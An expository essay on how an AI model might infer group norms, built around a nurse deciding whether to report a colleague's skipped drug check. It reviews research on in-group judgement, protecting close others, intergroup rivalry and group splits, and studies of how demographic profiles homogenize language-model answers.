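Nurses who work in different hospitals and have never met can have much the same idea of a good nurse, because that idea doesn't depend on whom they work with. An assistant can therefore expect identity-based norms to be fairly similar from place to place. It can also learn a good deal about them from outside the group, through professional codes and what nurses publicly say about their work. But the nurse these sources describe may be stricter or bolder than most real nurses.

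Relationship-based norms depend on who is friends with whom and what they care about, so they probably vary more from one group to the next. Two hospital wards with the same policy and training could settle on opposite habits. Close groups still influence their members, though. Postmes and Spears found no overall difference in influence between the two kinds of group, and colleagues on one ward may all handle a mistake in the same way. An assistant that knows only the hospital and the profession can't tell how they handle it.

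Even a detailed account from the user can mislead, because people sometimes enforce norms they don't believe in. In two of Horne's experiments, participants watched simulated group members choose between the letters X and W, then gave each member points. In the first experiment, the letters meant nothing, and participants did not penalise unusual choices. In the second, the instructions linked the choice to how many friends a person has, and participants gave fewer points to those who chose the less common letter, although the choice harmed nobody. Horne also found, in *Norm Enforcement in Heterogeneous Groups*, that isolated minority members enforced the majority's norms without following them, while majority members followed those norms without enforcing them.

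So if the nurse says that a colleague snapped at someone for holding up the drug round with a slow check, the assistant has learned what that colleague did, and perhaps what he thinks the others want, but not what the ward approves of. It would do better to ask how everyone else reacted. If they took his side, the ward probably expects quick checks. If they went quiet and somebody later apologised to the person he snapped at, he may have misjudged what the others want.

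An assistant should also find out whether the people the user cares about will know what she did. If Postmes and Spears's result holds outside the laboratory, her friends' expectations will affect her less when she can act anonymously, and her idea of a good nurse may affect her more. She might file an anonymous report about a check she would never mention in the break room. On a small ward, though, the friend whose opinion worried her may guess who filed it.

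## How each kind of group treats members who break its norms

Suppose the whole ward learns that the nurse's friend has been skipping the second check. Some colleagues may be angry with him for letting the profession down, while others may feel sorry for him and hope no manager finds out. Psychologists have studied both reactions, mostly in separate experiments. Research on group identification predicts that nurses will be harder on him than on an outsider who did the same thing, while research on close relationships predicts that his friends will protect him.

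### Harshness towards a group's own bad members

In 1988 Marques and colleagues asked Belgian students to judge other students, some Belgian and some North African. They rated likeable Belgians above likeable North Africans but unlikeable Belgians below unlikeable North Africans. Psychologists call this the black sheep effect. *Explaining Extremity in Evaluation of Group Members* (Bettencourt et al., 2015) describes the usual explanation, which is that a bad member threatens the group's claim to be better than others. Condemning him symbolically pushes him out and protects the group's good name. If so, a nurse who is proud of nursing should judge a careless nurse more harshly than an equally careless pharmacist.

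Surprise can also cause harsh judgements of this kind. According to expectancy-violation theory, people react most strongly to behaviour that contradicts a stereotype, whether or not they belong to the stereotyped group. In one experiment, White participants judged White job applicants who seemed unskilled more negatively than otherwise identical Black applicants. This result fits the black sheep effect, but some of the same researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment and included Black participants. If surprise is the cause, we would expect patients to judge a careless nurse as harshly as other nurses do.

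A third theory predicts the opposite of the black sheep effect. People usually know less about outsiders, so a single piece of bad news about one should count for more. In an experiment that supports this theory, White participants judged a weak Black applicant to law school less favourably than an identical White one. Bettencourt and colleagues combined 1,153 results from 201 studies and found considerable support for all three theories, each with limits. The black sheep effect is therefore one of several possible patterns in how people judge members of their own group.

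Many of the experiments behind it were also small. Two early ones had 66 and 37 participants, each divided among four groups, and small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they find. *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment* (Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues, 2023) reported six larger experiments with 1,132 people in France and the United States. Americans read a fake news story in which either American or foreign basketball fans had started a fight. French students read hostile remarks about homosexuality from someone aged 21 or someone aged 50. Other French participants read how a stubborn, self-satisfied person described himself or herself. On average, participants judged offenders from their own group and from other groups almost identically. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.06), well below the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally treat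 as a small effect.

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people are always harder on members of their own group. They are weaker evidence about identity-based ties, because some of the groups were little more than social categories. A 21-year-old French student may feel no attachment to other 21-year-olds. *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants* cites earlier studies in which people were generally unmoved by threats unrelated to their social identity. A stranger's hostile remarks probably don't threaten anyone's pride in being 21, but carelessness with drugs does bear on what nurses are proud of.

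However, direct evidence that identifying with a group makes people harsher toward members who break its norms is mixed. *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants* also refers to studies in which identification made a large difference. But in the two studies in *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19*, Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter (2026) found no evidence that social identity affected how harshly people judged members of their own group who broke pandemic norms. People did judge these members more harshly than members who kept the norms.

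Most of these studies measured ratings of people whom the participants never met, so participants had nothing to lose by rating them harshly. In a few, participants had a stake in how the other person behaved. In *Black sheep and expectancy violation*, White participants played a game with a Black or White partner who helped their team to win or lose. When the partner played badly, they were harder on White partners than on Black ones. *The black sheep effect*, a paper about how people judge robots in their own group, cites an experiment in which people bargaining over money punished unfairness more harshly when it came from their own group. But Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024) describe the evidence on how victims punish offenders as mixed. In some studies victims punish outsiders more, in others they punish members of their own group more, and in others there is no clear difference.

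An assistant shouldn't assume that a nurse who is proud of her profession will judge another nurse's mistake more harshly than a pharmacist's. It has somewhat more reason to expect this when the mistake goes against something nurses take pride in.

### Protecting people one is close to

The evidence that people are lenient towards close friends and relatives is more consistent, although most of it comes from imagined situations. Aaron Weidman and colleagues ran ten studies with 2,847 participants. According to *When people close to us behave immorally, we are inclined to protect them* (Warren, 2019), the studies began with participants naming nine people they knew, from distant acquaintances such as a postal worker to a romantic partner. They imagined seeing each one commit a crime, ranging from illegally downloading a file to burglary, and then being questioned by a police officer. People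 were more likely to say they would lie for someone close, and the difference was largest for the most serious crimes.

In three further studies, participants rated crimes as about equally immoral whether or not the offender was close to them, so they generally had not persuaded themselves that the crime was harmless. They thought lying for someone close to them was in their own interest as well as the offender's. Walter Sowden, one of the researchers, writes for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that participants justified the lie by saying they would punish the person themselves.

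If nurses behave the same way, the nurse might be more reluctant to report her friend when a patient could have died than when the check was a formality, because he would have more to lose. Her profession's code is strictest when a patient could have died. She could be very angry with him in private and still not give the manager his name.

Weidman's team also found that people were less inclined to protect someone close after a serious offence if they thought about the situation in the third person, using their own name instead of "I". So an assistant might get one answer by asking the nurse what she would do and another by asking her to describe the situation as though it had happened to somebody else, and neither would necessarily be the norm she lives by.

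People may protect family members more than they protect friends. *Re-examining the role of family relationships in structuring perceived helping obligations* (McManus, Mason and Young, 2021) reviews research in which people said they were less likely to blow the whistle on relatives than on people outside the family. The bookkeeper who finds her brother's private expenses in the firm's accounts may therefore feel more pressure to keep quiet than the nurse does.

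Participants in the four studies in *When the Ones We Love Misbehave* (Forbes and Stellar, 2022) read about hypothetical wrongs, recalled real ones, reported wrongs from their daily lives, or learned something new and bad about a person. When the offender was close to them, they felt less critical of him, judged him more leniently and had less desire to punish or criticise him. They also felt more self-directed emotions such as shame or guilt, and there was some evidence that they judged their own morality more harshly.

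The leniency seems at odds with Weidman's finding that people rate a friend's crime as just as immoral as a stranger's. Both could be true if people condemn what a friend did without thinking much worse of the friend. The emotions are evidence too, since if the nurse feels ashamed of what her friend did, she presumably thinks he broke a standard that applies to him.

How far people protect their friends also varies between countries. In *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others* (2024), Baldwin, Berg and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments on protecting close others were all American. They therefore ran four studies in the United States and Japan, with 2,688 participants in total. In the first, people imagined seeing someone they knew commit a crime and rated from one to six how likely they were to protect that person from the police. Americans averaged 4.51 for someone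 close and 3.45 for someone distant, a difference of 1.06 points. Japanese participants averaged 3.56 and 3.15, a difference of 0.41.

American participants were also much more likely than Japanese participants to think it loyal to keep quiet, while Japanese participants were more likely to think it loyal to tell the officer. If a user tells an assistant that loyalty matters to her, the assistant still has to find out whom she wants to be loyal to.

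Baldwin and colleagues attribute the difference between the countries to concern for society, and they tested this in two experiments. In one, 941 Americans imagined visiting a planet called Zorp. Some read that its inhabitants make decisions by considering their own and their friends' interests, and others that they consider the interests of the whole colony. Those who read about the colony were less protective of offenders, by about a third of a point on the six-point scale, and the reduction was similar for close and distant offenders. In the other experiment, some participants imagined that they were the victim. Japanese participants then became more protective of people close to them, and the difference between the countries disappeared. They seem to have felt freer to protect a friend when no one else was affected.

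This is weak evidence about any particular Japanese or American user, because the ratings varied a lot within each country. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random American in the first study would be more protective of a close friend than a random Japanese participant only about two-thirds of the time. The researchers also recruited participants online, asked about hypothetical crimes, and did not preregister their analyses.

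### Who does the punishing

Weidman's participants said they would deal with the offender themselves. Tepe and Faber (2026) have since studied this kind of private punishment in more detail in *The Relational Nature of Punishment*, which reports five preregistered experiments with 2,170 participants. They separated institutional punishment, which authorities impose, from relational punishment, which people impose themselves. When someone close to them wronged a third person, participants wanted less institutional punishment than for someone distant, but they imposed more relational punishment and were more likely to confront the offender.

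The closer people were to an offender, the less willing they were to report the offence to the police and the more willing they were to confront the offender themselves. Both tendencies held across offences of different severity. People's tolerance of a friend's offence therefore depends on who would do the punishing, and a researcher who asked only about the police or only about confrontation would miss this.

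Participants blamed themselves as well as the offender, and saw themselves as partly victim and partly perpetrator. The nurse might similarly resent her friend for putting her in this position and feel guilty that she didn't step in while he was preparing the dose.

Forbes and Stellar found that people had less desire to punish or criticise those close to them, which seems to contradict Tepe and Faber. A Dutch diary study suggests how both could be right. For *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) asked 257 adults to spend two weeks reporting behaviour they considered immoral, unacceptable or improper. Participants described 1,507 incidents, along with what they had felt like doing in response and what they had done. The more they valued an offender, the less they wanted to punish him, but they were more likely to confront him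 and less likely to gossip about or avoid him.

People may not think of confronting a friend as punishment. The nurse could tell her friend to stop skipping checks because she Wants him to keep his job. Molho and colleagues suggest that people also have more to gain from changing the behaviour of someone they value, and a better idea of how that person will react. When they don't care about a colleague, it is easier to complain to somebody else and avoid that colleague.

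The diaries are the best evidence here of what people do when someone they know behaves badly, because participants reported real incidents soon after they happened. However, the confrontations are self-reported, and nobody observed them. Other results from the study give reasons to doubt that the nurse will speak up. Participants confronted the offender in 35.4% of the incidents they reported in the daily surveys, and told someone else about it in 44.1%. They were less likely to confront the offender when they had only observed the offence, had less power than the offender, or thought the behaviour was more wrong. The nurse only observed the missed check, since the patient was the one at risk. If her friend is also senior to her, that is another reason to expect that she won't confront her.

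So people who promise to deal with a friend privately may not follow through. Weidman and colleagues suspect that making such a plan lets people keep thinking of themselves as moral while they protect the relationship. If the nurse tells an assistant that she will talk to her friend, the assistant learns what she thinks she ought to do, but it can't assume she will do it.

"Dealing with it privately" can also mean different things. In another of Baldwin's studies, participants imagined a friend committing a crime near a police officer who didn't notice, and wrote down what they would do. Japanese participants were more likely to try to persuade the friend to put things right, for instance by going to the police. Americans were more likely to ask the friend for an explanation or to help him, for instance by warning him about the officer. The two groups did not differ reliably in how often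 they said they would report the friend. A nurse who persuades her friend to report his own mistake enforces the norm, while one who helps him tidy up the paperwork does not, though both could truthfully say they had kept it between themselves.

### Judging a colleague as a nurse or as a friend

The same person can be both a fellow nurse and a friend, so people have to decide, usually without thinking about it, whether to see him as a colleague or as a friend. In *A Dual-Identity Model of Responses to Deviance in Online Groups*, Nicholls and Rice (2017) offer a theory of how people respond to misbehaviour in each case. They developed it for mild and moderate misbehaviour online and present no new data, but the theory can be applied to a hospital ward.

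Their example is a Facebook group for supporters of a presidential candidate. A member posts that she disagrees with the candidate's immigration policy. Most members see her as a supporter attacking their side, so they defend the group. But her friends in the group may already know that she has unusual views about immigration. They can see that the post breaks the group's norm, though it doesn't surprise them or make them think worse of her.

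Nicholls and Rice expect that when people see an offender as a group member, their response will depend on his place in the group. Members tend to be gentle with newcomers, who may not know the rules yet, and harder on established members and repeat offenders. Someone who closely fits the group's idea of a typical member can get away with small lapses, but other members judge him more harshly if he does something that threatens the group. Members are also unlikely to confront anyone unless they feel they can do it successfully.

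When people see a group member as an individual, they compare his behaviour with what they expect from him. If the behaviour is clearly bad, they judge it as bad even if they like him. If its meaning is unclear, their judgement depends on how much they value his company or what he can do for them. A nurse who likes her colleague might put one hurried check down to a busy shift, while one who dislikes him sees laziness. If he falsified a record to hide a missed check, both would probably think he had done wrong, though the nurse who likes him might still want to keep it from the manager.

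The theory therefore gives an assistant a reason not to treat leniency as a sign of friendship. Nurses who barely know a new colleague might overlook his first missed check because he is new, and overlook a lapse by the ward's most respected nurse because they think of her as a model nurse. The theory also suggests that one nurse could react differently to the same colleague on different days. In a meeting about patient safety, she may see him mainly as a nurse, but when he tells her over coffee that he hasn't been sleeping, she may see him mainly as a friend.

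### What can be inferred from leniency

An assistant that hears that nobody reported the nurse's friend should not conclude that her ward has no norm of checking doses. As an invented example, suppose the assistant starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the ward has the norm. Suppose also that colleagues fail to report a friend 80% of the time on wards with the norm, because they would rather protect him, and 95% of the time on wards without it. After hearing that nobody reported him, the assistant should put the chance that the norm exists at .80 / (.80 + .95), or about 46%, which is only slightly lower than where it started.

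The assistant would learn much more from hearing that a colleague had taken him aside. If that happens 60% of the time on wards with the norm and 10% of the time on wards without it, the chance that the norm exists rises from 50% to about 86% (.60 / (.60 + .10)). The real percentages are unknown and probably differ between wards. But research on close relationships suggests that people often don't tell the authorities about a friend even when they think he has done wrong, so their silence is poor evidence of approval.

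The ward may have two norms, one about checking doses and another about who should deal with people who don't check them. Horne calls the second kind a metanorm. Colleagues who expect one another to check every insulin dose may also expect one another not to involve the manager, and the nurse could get into trouble with them for breaking either norm. Even if the assistant understands the ward's discretion, it still has to decide whether to go along with it.

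The assistant could ask the nurse what happened after the last missed check that people knew about. If a colleague spoke to the person privately and they started checking properly again, the ward enforced its norm without anyone filing a report. If people joked about it and nothing changed, the norm may exist only in the hospital's policy.

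## Norms about outsiders and conflict between groups

The nurse's ward also has norms about people who don't work there. Suppose it shares a small stock of infusion pumps with the ward upstairs, and each ward believes the other hoards them. Staff on her ward don't lend pumps upstairs, and they tease anyone who does. Refusing to lend is as much a norm as settling mistakes privately, so an assistant that learned the ward's norms would learn this one too.

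### Why people compare their group with others

Around 1970, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues tried to find out how little it takes for people to favour their own group. They divided participants into two groups by something trivial, such as whether they tended to overestimate or underestimate the number of dots in a picture. Participants didn't know who else was in their group. They then split money or points between one anonymous member of each group, and on average they gave more to the member of their own. Psychologists call these minimal-group experiments.

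Social identity theory, which Tajfel developed with John Turner, explains this favouritism through comparison. As Yuki and Takemura (2014) describe it in *Intergroup Comparison and Intragroup Relationships*, people who think of themselves as members of a category draw part of their self-worth from the category's worth. Members can judge that worth only against other groups, so they look for comparisons that favour their own. Yuki and Takemura think this theory fits common-identity groups, whereas members of common-bond groups may see their group more as a network of distinct people.

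On this account, a nurse's pride in having the best-run ward in the hospital depends on other wards being run worse. Ren and colleagues used the same idea on MovieLens, ranking the groups against each other to build attachment.

People don't always favour their own group in these experiments. *Predicting intergroup fairness and ingroup bias in the minimal group paradigm* notes that researchers have also seen people divide things fairly, although participants in its own study generally rated members of their own group more favourably.

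People could also favour their own group because they hope for something in return. In the standard experiment everybody hands out rewards, so someone who favours her own group may expect its other members to favour her. Yuki and Takemura review Japanese experiments that removed this possibility by telling some participants that a lottery had chosen them as the only person in their group who would hand out rewards. Those participants did not favour their own group. Similar experiments in North America and Australia still found favouritism when nobody could return it, though Yuki and Takemura cite a later study as a possible exception.

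The nurse could therefore refuse to lend a pump because she thinks her ward deserves it more, or because she wants her colleagues to save one for her next week. An assistant might find out which reason applies by asking whether she would lend one if nobody on her ward would know.

### Attachment without hostility

In 1906 the sociologist William Graham Sumner claimed that loyalty within a group and hatred of outsiders grow together, because groups form to fight over scarce resources. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argues that people can be loyal to their group without hating outsiders. She and Donald Campbell had studied 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, almost all of which rated themselves above the others on traits such as honesty and friendliness. How highly a group rated itself was essentially uncorrelated with how much distance it kept from the others. With only 30 groups,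 though, a correlation of zero in the data is compatible with a true correlation of up to about .36 in either direction, so there may still be a moderate link.

Brewer also cites a variation on the minimal-group experiments in which favouritism almost disappears when participants have to hand out costs or something unpleasant instead of rewards. They seem willing to give their own group extra but reluctant to make the other group suffer. Yuki and Takemura cite a study of football fans in which strength of attachment was also a poor guide to favouritism. Japanese fans favoured their own side less than American fans did, although both identified with it equally strongly.

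Brewer thinks groups have boundaries because cooperation is risky. Someone who helps everybody will lose out to people who never help back, so people limit their help to a group whose members have accepted the same obligation. They can then trust any member, including one they have never met. For this to work, outsiders must be recognisably different, but they don't have to be enemies. As one person in the East African study put it, "we have our ways and they have their ways".

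Favouritism can still do harm without any hostility. If there are six pumps and the nurse's ward keeps five, patients upstairs go without, even if nobody dislikes them. Brewer similarly argues that much racial discrimination may come from people reserving their trust and sympathy for their own group.

She also describes when attachment does turn into hostility. One condition is threat. In a South African study, Black participants who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes to Afrikaners, with whom they saw a conflict, but not to English Whites. Another is a shared standard of success. If both wards pride themselves on their safety record, only one can be the safest, but if one prides itself instead on getting patients home quickly, each can feel superior without disputing the other's claim. Groups may also come to despise outsiders when they treat their own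 customs as moral rules, and leaders can encourage fear of outsiders to gain support.

So an assistant that knows the nurse is proud of her ward can't conclude that she dislikes the one upstairs. It would learn more about her attitude toward that ward from hearing that the hospital plans to close one of the two.

### Friends, newcomers and acquaintances on the other side

For someone whose ties are to particular people, everyone else is an outsider, including strangers in the same social category. Two of the studies in Yuki and Takemura's review compare how people treat friends and strangers. In one, Hong Kong students were less likely than American students to pursue a dispute with a close friend, but more likely to pursue one with a stranger. In the other, researchers showed Hong Kong students either Chinese or American symbols before a game. The Chinese symbols made them cooperate more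 with friends but didn't change how they treated strangers. So people can favour their friends with or without being harsher to outsiders.

Newcomers probably have a harder time in common-bond groups. If Brewer is right that shared membership is enough for trust, a newly qualified nurse can expect some trust from other nurses on her first day. But her nursing registration doesn't make her part of their circle of friends. She may eat lunch alone for months without anyone disliking her, because the others already have people to sit with. This is an inference from Brewer's account and would need testing on real wards.

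Relationships can also lead people to trust someone outside their group. In *Cross-Cultural Differences in Relationship- and Group-Based Trust*, Yuki, Maddux and colleagues (2005) tested whether people trust a stranger because they share a category or because they might have an acquaintance in common. In one of their two experiments, a stranger had $11 to divide with the participant. The participant could take a guaranteed $3 or an unknown amount that the stranger had already decided to give. Choosing the unknown amount showed trust in the stranger's generosity. The stranger came from the participant's own university, from another university where the participant had an acquaintance, or from one where the participant knew nobody.

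Yuki and colleagues reported that Americans trusted strangers from their own university most, and that having an acquaintance at the other university made no difference to their trust in strangers from there. Japanese participants trusted a stranger from an acquaintance's university as much as one from their own. This apparent contrast between trust based on social categories and trust based on relationships may not be reliable. Imada, Tsudaka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intergroup cooperation in the United States and Japan* that neither experiment found a statistically significant difference between the countries in how the stranger's university affected trust. Yuki and colleagues had drawn their conclusion by analysing each country separately.

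Imada and colleagues ran a larger, preregistered test with 332 Japanese and 345 American students. With both countries combined, students trusted a partner from their own university or from an acquaintance's university more than one from a university where they knew nobody. On a five-point scale, trust in these three partners averaged, in that order, 2.50, 2.56 and 2.15 among Japanese students and 2.79, 2.96 and 2.71 among American students. Again, the pattern did not differ reliably between the countries. Students could also send the partner money, which the researchers doubled, but the partner's university did not reliably affect how much they sent.

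So knowing someone in another group may make its members seem about as trustworthy as members of one's own, at least when people describe their trust in a questionnaire. An assistant shouldn't guess from a user's nationality or gender whether she bases trust on a shared group or on personal connections. William Maddux and Brewer did conclude from a similar game with 147 students in Ohio that men look more for a shared group and women for personal connections. innovations-report's *Who do you trust?* describes that study.

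None of these experiments compared hostility in common-identity groups with hostility in common-bond groups. They measured favouritism, trust and cooperation, and several compared countries, which is at best a rough substitute for comparing kinds of group. The theory gives good reasons to expect more rivalry from identity-based ties, but there is little direct evidence of this.

### How groups split

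Outsiders are sometimes former members. In *From Fault Line to Group Fission*, Hart and Van Vugt studied when people want to break up a group and whom they want to take with them. In their account, subgroups might make a split more likely, or they might only determine who leaves with whom once something else has caused a conflict.

In their first study, 92 postgraduates imagined sharing a house with five other students. Some read that the housemates got on well, and others read that certain housemates shirked the cleaning and came home noisily at night. The housemates were either all postgraduates or two postgraduates and three undergraduates. When there was conflict, 88.6% wanted to move out with some of the others, compared with 22.9% when there was none. Having undergraduates in the house did not reliably change this. But when participants had to pick two housemates to leave with, 80.0%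 of those in the mixed house picked the two postgraduates. In the all-postgraduate house, 14.0% picked the two housemates with the same names, close to the 10% expected by chance.

The second study put 104 students into groups of six to play an investment game. In each of six rounds, everyone received £3 to keep or invest. If at least four invested, all six got a £5 bonus, so a free rider ended the round with £8 and an investor with £5. If fewer than four invested, the investors lost their money. The researchers controlled the reported results so that the group earned the bonus in either two or four rounds. They also told participants that their tastes and opinions resembled either everyone's or only two members'. Of those whose groups mostly failed, 51.9% wanted to split into two groups of three, against 9.6% of those whose groups mostly succeeded. Subgroups again had no reliable effect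 on the wish to split, but 84.3% of participants with two similar members chose exactly those two, against 7.5% of those who resembled everyone.

Participants in that study couldn't see who the free riders were. In the third study, with 46 students, they could, and in the subgroup condition the two members who contributed most were also the two similar ones. Of the participants with subgroups, 73.9% wanted to split, hardly more than the 69.6% without them. When choosing partners, 69.6% of those with subgroups picked the two good contributors, but only 21.7% of those without subgroups did. People seem to have relied much more on similarity than on the behavior they had just seen. After the split, the investment rate rose from 63% to 85%, though participants may have contributed more partly because others could now see what each person did.

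These subgroups were students of the same status or strangers with similar tastes, and none of the participants had friendships at stake. If friendship works the same way, an assistant could use the nurse's friendships to predict whose side she is likely to take in a dispute on her ward, but not whether the dispute will split the ward. Hart and Van Vugt expect loyalties to be stronger in real groups, which could make splits more likely than in the laboratory.

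They also expect groups that exist for a shared opinion to split for reasons other than free riding. The Church of England's conflict over ordaining women was about what the church should stand for. A member with an identity-based tie to the church might leave over such a question even if her friends stay, while one who comes for her friends might leave with them without having an opinion on ordination.

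### Bringing rival groups together

Hospital managers might try to end the feud over the pumps by giving the two wards a common goal, or by telling them that they are now one department. Brewer thinks common goals can make conflict between groups worse, although many psychologists have recommended them as a cure. Having to rely on each other reminds rivals that they lack the trust that already lets members of a single group cooperate.

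Merging groups can also threaten what people value about their own. In Brewer's theory of optimal distinctiveness, people need both to belong and to be different from others, and a fairly small group with a clear boundary satisfies both needs. A nurse whose ward is merged into "Surgical Services" may hold to the ward's old ways more firmly than before. Arguing largely from theory, Brewer expects this reaction most from people who have invested in only one group identity, some of whom may refuse to cooperate even when their own group would benefit.

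The studies of splitting suggest that sharing a name doesn't make people forget a division. In Hart and Van Vugt's second study, all participants belonged to the same group of six, but those who thought they resembled only two of the others identified less with the whole group than those who thought they resembled everyone. They also invested less often, 57% of the time compared with 73%.

A shared identity may work better when people already have it. Imada and colleagues were surprised that students didn't favour their own universities when money was at stake, and suggest as one possible explanation that participants saw their partners simply as fellow students. The two wards' nurses might likewise cooperate as nurses without being asked to stop identifying with their wards. Managers could also deal with the pumps themselves. Huo and colleagues (2005) suggest that authorities who treat people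 fairly and politely can keep their support while reconciling disagreements.

Someone who stays for her friends may react to a merger differently. She has little reason to mind a change of name, but she would mind a new rota that put her friends on other shifts. An assistant helping her object to the merger needs to know which of these changes she objects to.

### A message to the ward upstairs

Suppose the nurse wants the two wards to lend each other a second nurse for drug checks at night, and asks an assistant to write to the ward upstairs. An assistant that had adopted all of her ward's norms might tell her not to ask, or write a grudging message with a remark about the pumps, and neither would help her get the arrangement she wants.

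The feud still matters to the advice because her colleagues may resent finding out that she went upstairs for help. The assistant should warn her of this and perhaps suggest that she mention the idea to them first.

Based on Brewer's account, the message could propose a limited exchange that leaves each ward's procedures alone, and avoid both "we're all one team" and any comparison of safety records. If the nurse knows somebody upstairs, she could write to that person first. The evidence that acquaintances increase trust is weak, but she would lose nothing by trying.

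More generally, norms about outsiders call for caution because they can harm people who have no say in them. The nurse's colleagues created and enforce the norm against lending pumps, but it disadvantages the people upstairs, who have no say in it. Her colleagues' approval can't justify sending a contemptuous message to people who never accepted the norm. The same objection applies to the ward's practice of settling drug errors privately, because patients have no say in it.

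Some rivalries have rules that both sides accept. Suppose the secretary of a football supporters' club asks an assistant to write a message to a rival club before a match. Both clubs may expect insults, and a courteous letter would seem odd. The assistant could ask what the rivals wrote last time and, if they sent a rude poem, could reasonably help write a ruder one.

The nurse might also have a genuine complaint. If the ward upstairs has kept four pumps since Monday, the assistant can help her say so and ask for them back without repeating her colleagues' theory that everyone up there is a thief. The nurses upstairs may be asking the same assistant for help with their own complaint. If it accepts each ward's description of the other, its messages will confirm what both wards already suspect. Before drafting anything, it could ask the nurse how the staff upstairs would explain what happened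 to the pumps.

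## Inferring norms from a user's social categories

Suppose the nurse has never told the assistant about her ward, but its memory has a demographic profile that describes her as a nurse, 38, Spanish and Catholic. The model reads this profile as text before her question. In the writing that a model learns from, people who are Spanish or Catholic express some opinions more often than others, so the profile can change its answer even when she only asks about a missed drug check.

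Researchers have mostly studied this effect with surveys of values, because they can compare a model's answers with those of real people. These surveys give only indirect evidence about the norms a person lives by, which also depend on what others expect of her.

### How a profile changes a model's answers

Country seems to be the most informative of the usual categories. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, work and morality, to compare groups that differed in one characteristic and matched on the rest. Answers differed more between countries than between genders in about 92% of comparisons, and more between countries than between education levels in about 82%.

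Models also respond to a user's country, but their answers often don't match those of the people who live there. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models 101 questions from the same survey. They told the model which country the user came from, asked it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. They measured how far its answer was from the country's real answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

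When no country was mentioned, GPT-5.4's answers were 0.343 away from those of people in the user's country. Adding information about the country changed the model's answers by 0.166 on average but brought them only 0.007 closer. Asking for a prediction brought them 0.073 closer. Prediction worked best for three of the four models, while for Claude Sonnet 4.6 all three approaches brought the answers about 0.02 closer. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because a single answer can't match everyone in a country where people disagree.

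A user who mentions her country hasn't asked what people there think, so GPT-5.4's answers didn't have to move closer to theirs. But its answers did change, mostly without becoming more typical of the country. If an assistant needs to know what Spanish nurses expect, it would probably do better to predict that explicitly, and then decide what to advise, than to let the word "Spanish" influence its advice directly.

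Cheng and colleagues found similarly mixed effects in open-ended conversations. When a prompt named the country, Gemini 2 Flash misled users about interpersonal norms 16% of the time, down from 22%. GPT-4o's rate stayed at 15%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 4% to 7%. These are older models, and the study used another language model to identify violations.

### Right about the group, wrong about its members

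Suppose five nurses rate from 1 to 10 how acceptable it is to report a colleague without speaking to him first, and they answer 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The average is 5. A model that answers 5 for every nurse matches the group's average but only one nurse's rating, and it is off by 1 or 3 points for each of the others.

Even a model that reproduces the full range of opinion can be wrong about individuals. If it predicted 8, 6, 5, 4 and 2 for the same five nurses, the average and spread would be correct, but its predictions would be off by an average of 3.2 points instead of 1.6.

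Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, found a large gap of this kind in the European Social Survey. Two small models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answered 42 questions on behalf of 685 people in each of 30 countries. When Qwen had only a person's gender, age and birth year, the correlation between its country averages and the real ones was −0.03 for the typical question. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. The name alone did just as well, and more detailed profiles brought no consistent improvement.

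Within countries, the models' answers hardly reflected the differences between individuals. For the typical question, the correlation between their answers and people's real answers never exceeded 0.028. This was partly because the models misread some of the answer scales, but after Wang labelled both ends of the scale in words, the correlation on a set of 22 questions was still only 0.079.

An ordinary regression on five demographic characteristics reached a correlation of 0.21, so the models were failing to use information that the profiles contained. But even the regression accounted for only about 4% (0.21 squared) of the variation between people in the same country. A larger model might use the categories better than Qwen did, but these results suggest that they contain little useful information. Knowing that the nurse is Spanish helps to distinguish her from a Japanese nurse, but not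 from another Spanish nurse.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality. Models predicted people's scores on a questionnaire from text those people had written. Many models' predictions stayed close to the scores people usually get, so a low average error often didn't show that a model had captured the individual.

### A test of whether profiles erase individuality

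Homogenization is a model's tendency to give members of a category answers that are closer to the group's typical answer than their own answers are. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured it using 1,000 World Values Survey participants. Seven models answered 55 questions, five from each of 11 topics, under three conditions. In the first, the model received no information about the person. In the second, it received a profile with the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, it received a conversation about careers or investments between a chatbot and a simulated user with that profile.

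They measured accuracy by correlating the model's 55 answers with the person's own 55 answers, then averaging over all the people:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ r(model's answers for person i, person i's own answers)

They also worked out the typical answers of each group a person belonged to, by taking the group's median answer to every question. The homogenization rate compares two distances from those typical answers:

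homogenization rate = share of people for whom d(model's answers, typical answers) < d(person's own answers, typical answers)

Here d is the straight-line distance across all 55 questions. Each person belonged to six groups, one for each characteristic, so Zhong and colleagues averaged the rate over the six. For a human baseline, they replaced the model's answers with those of another member of the same group, which gave a rate of about 50%.

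| Model | Accuracy: no information | Accuracy: profile | Accuracy: dialogue (careers / investments) | Homogenization: profile | Homogenization: dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
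| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

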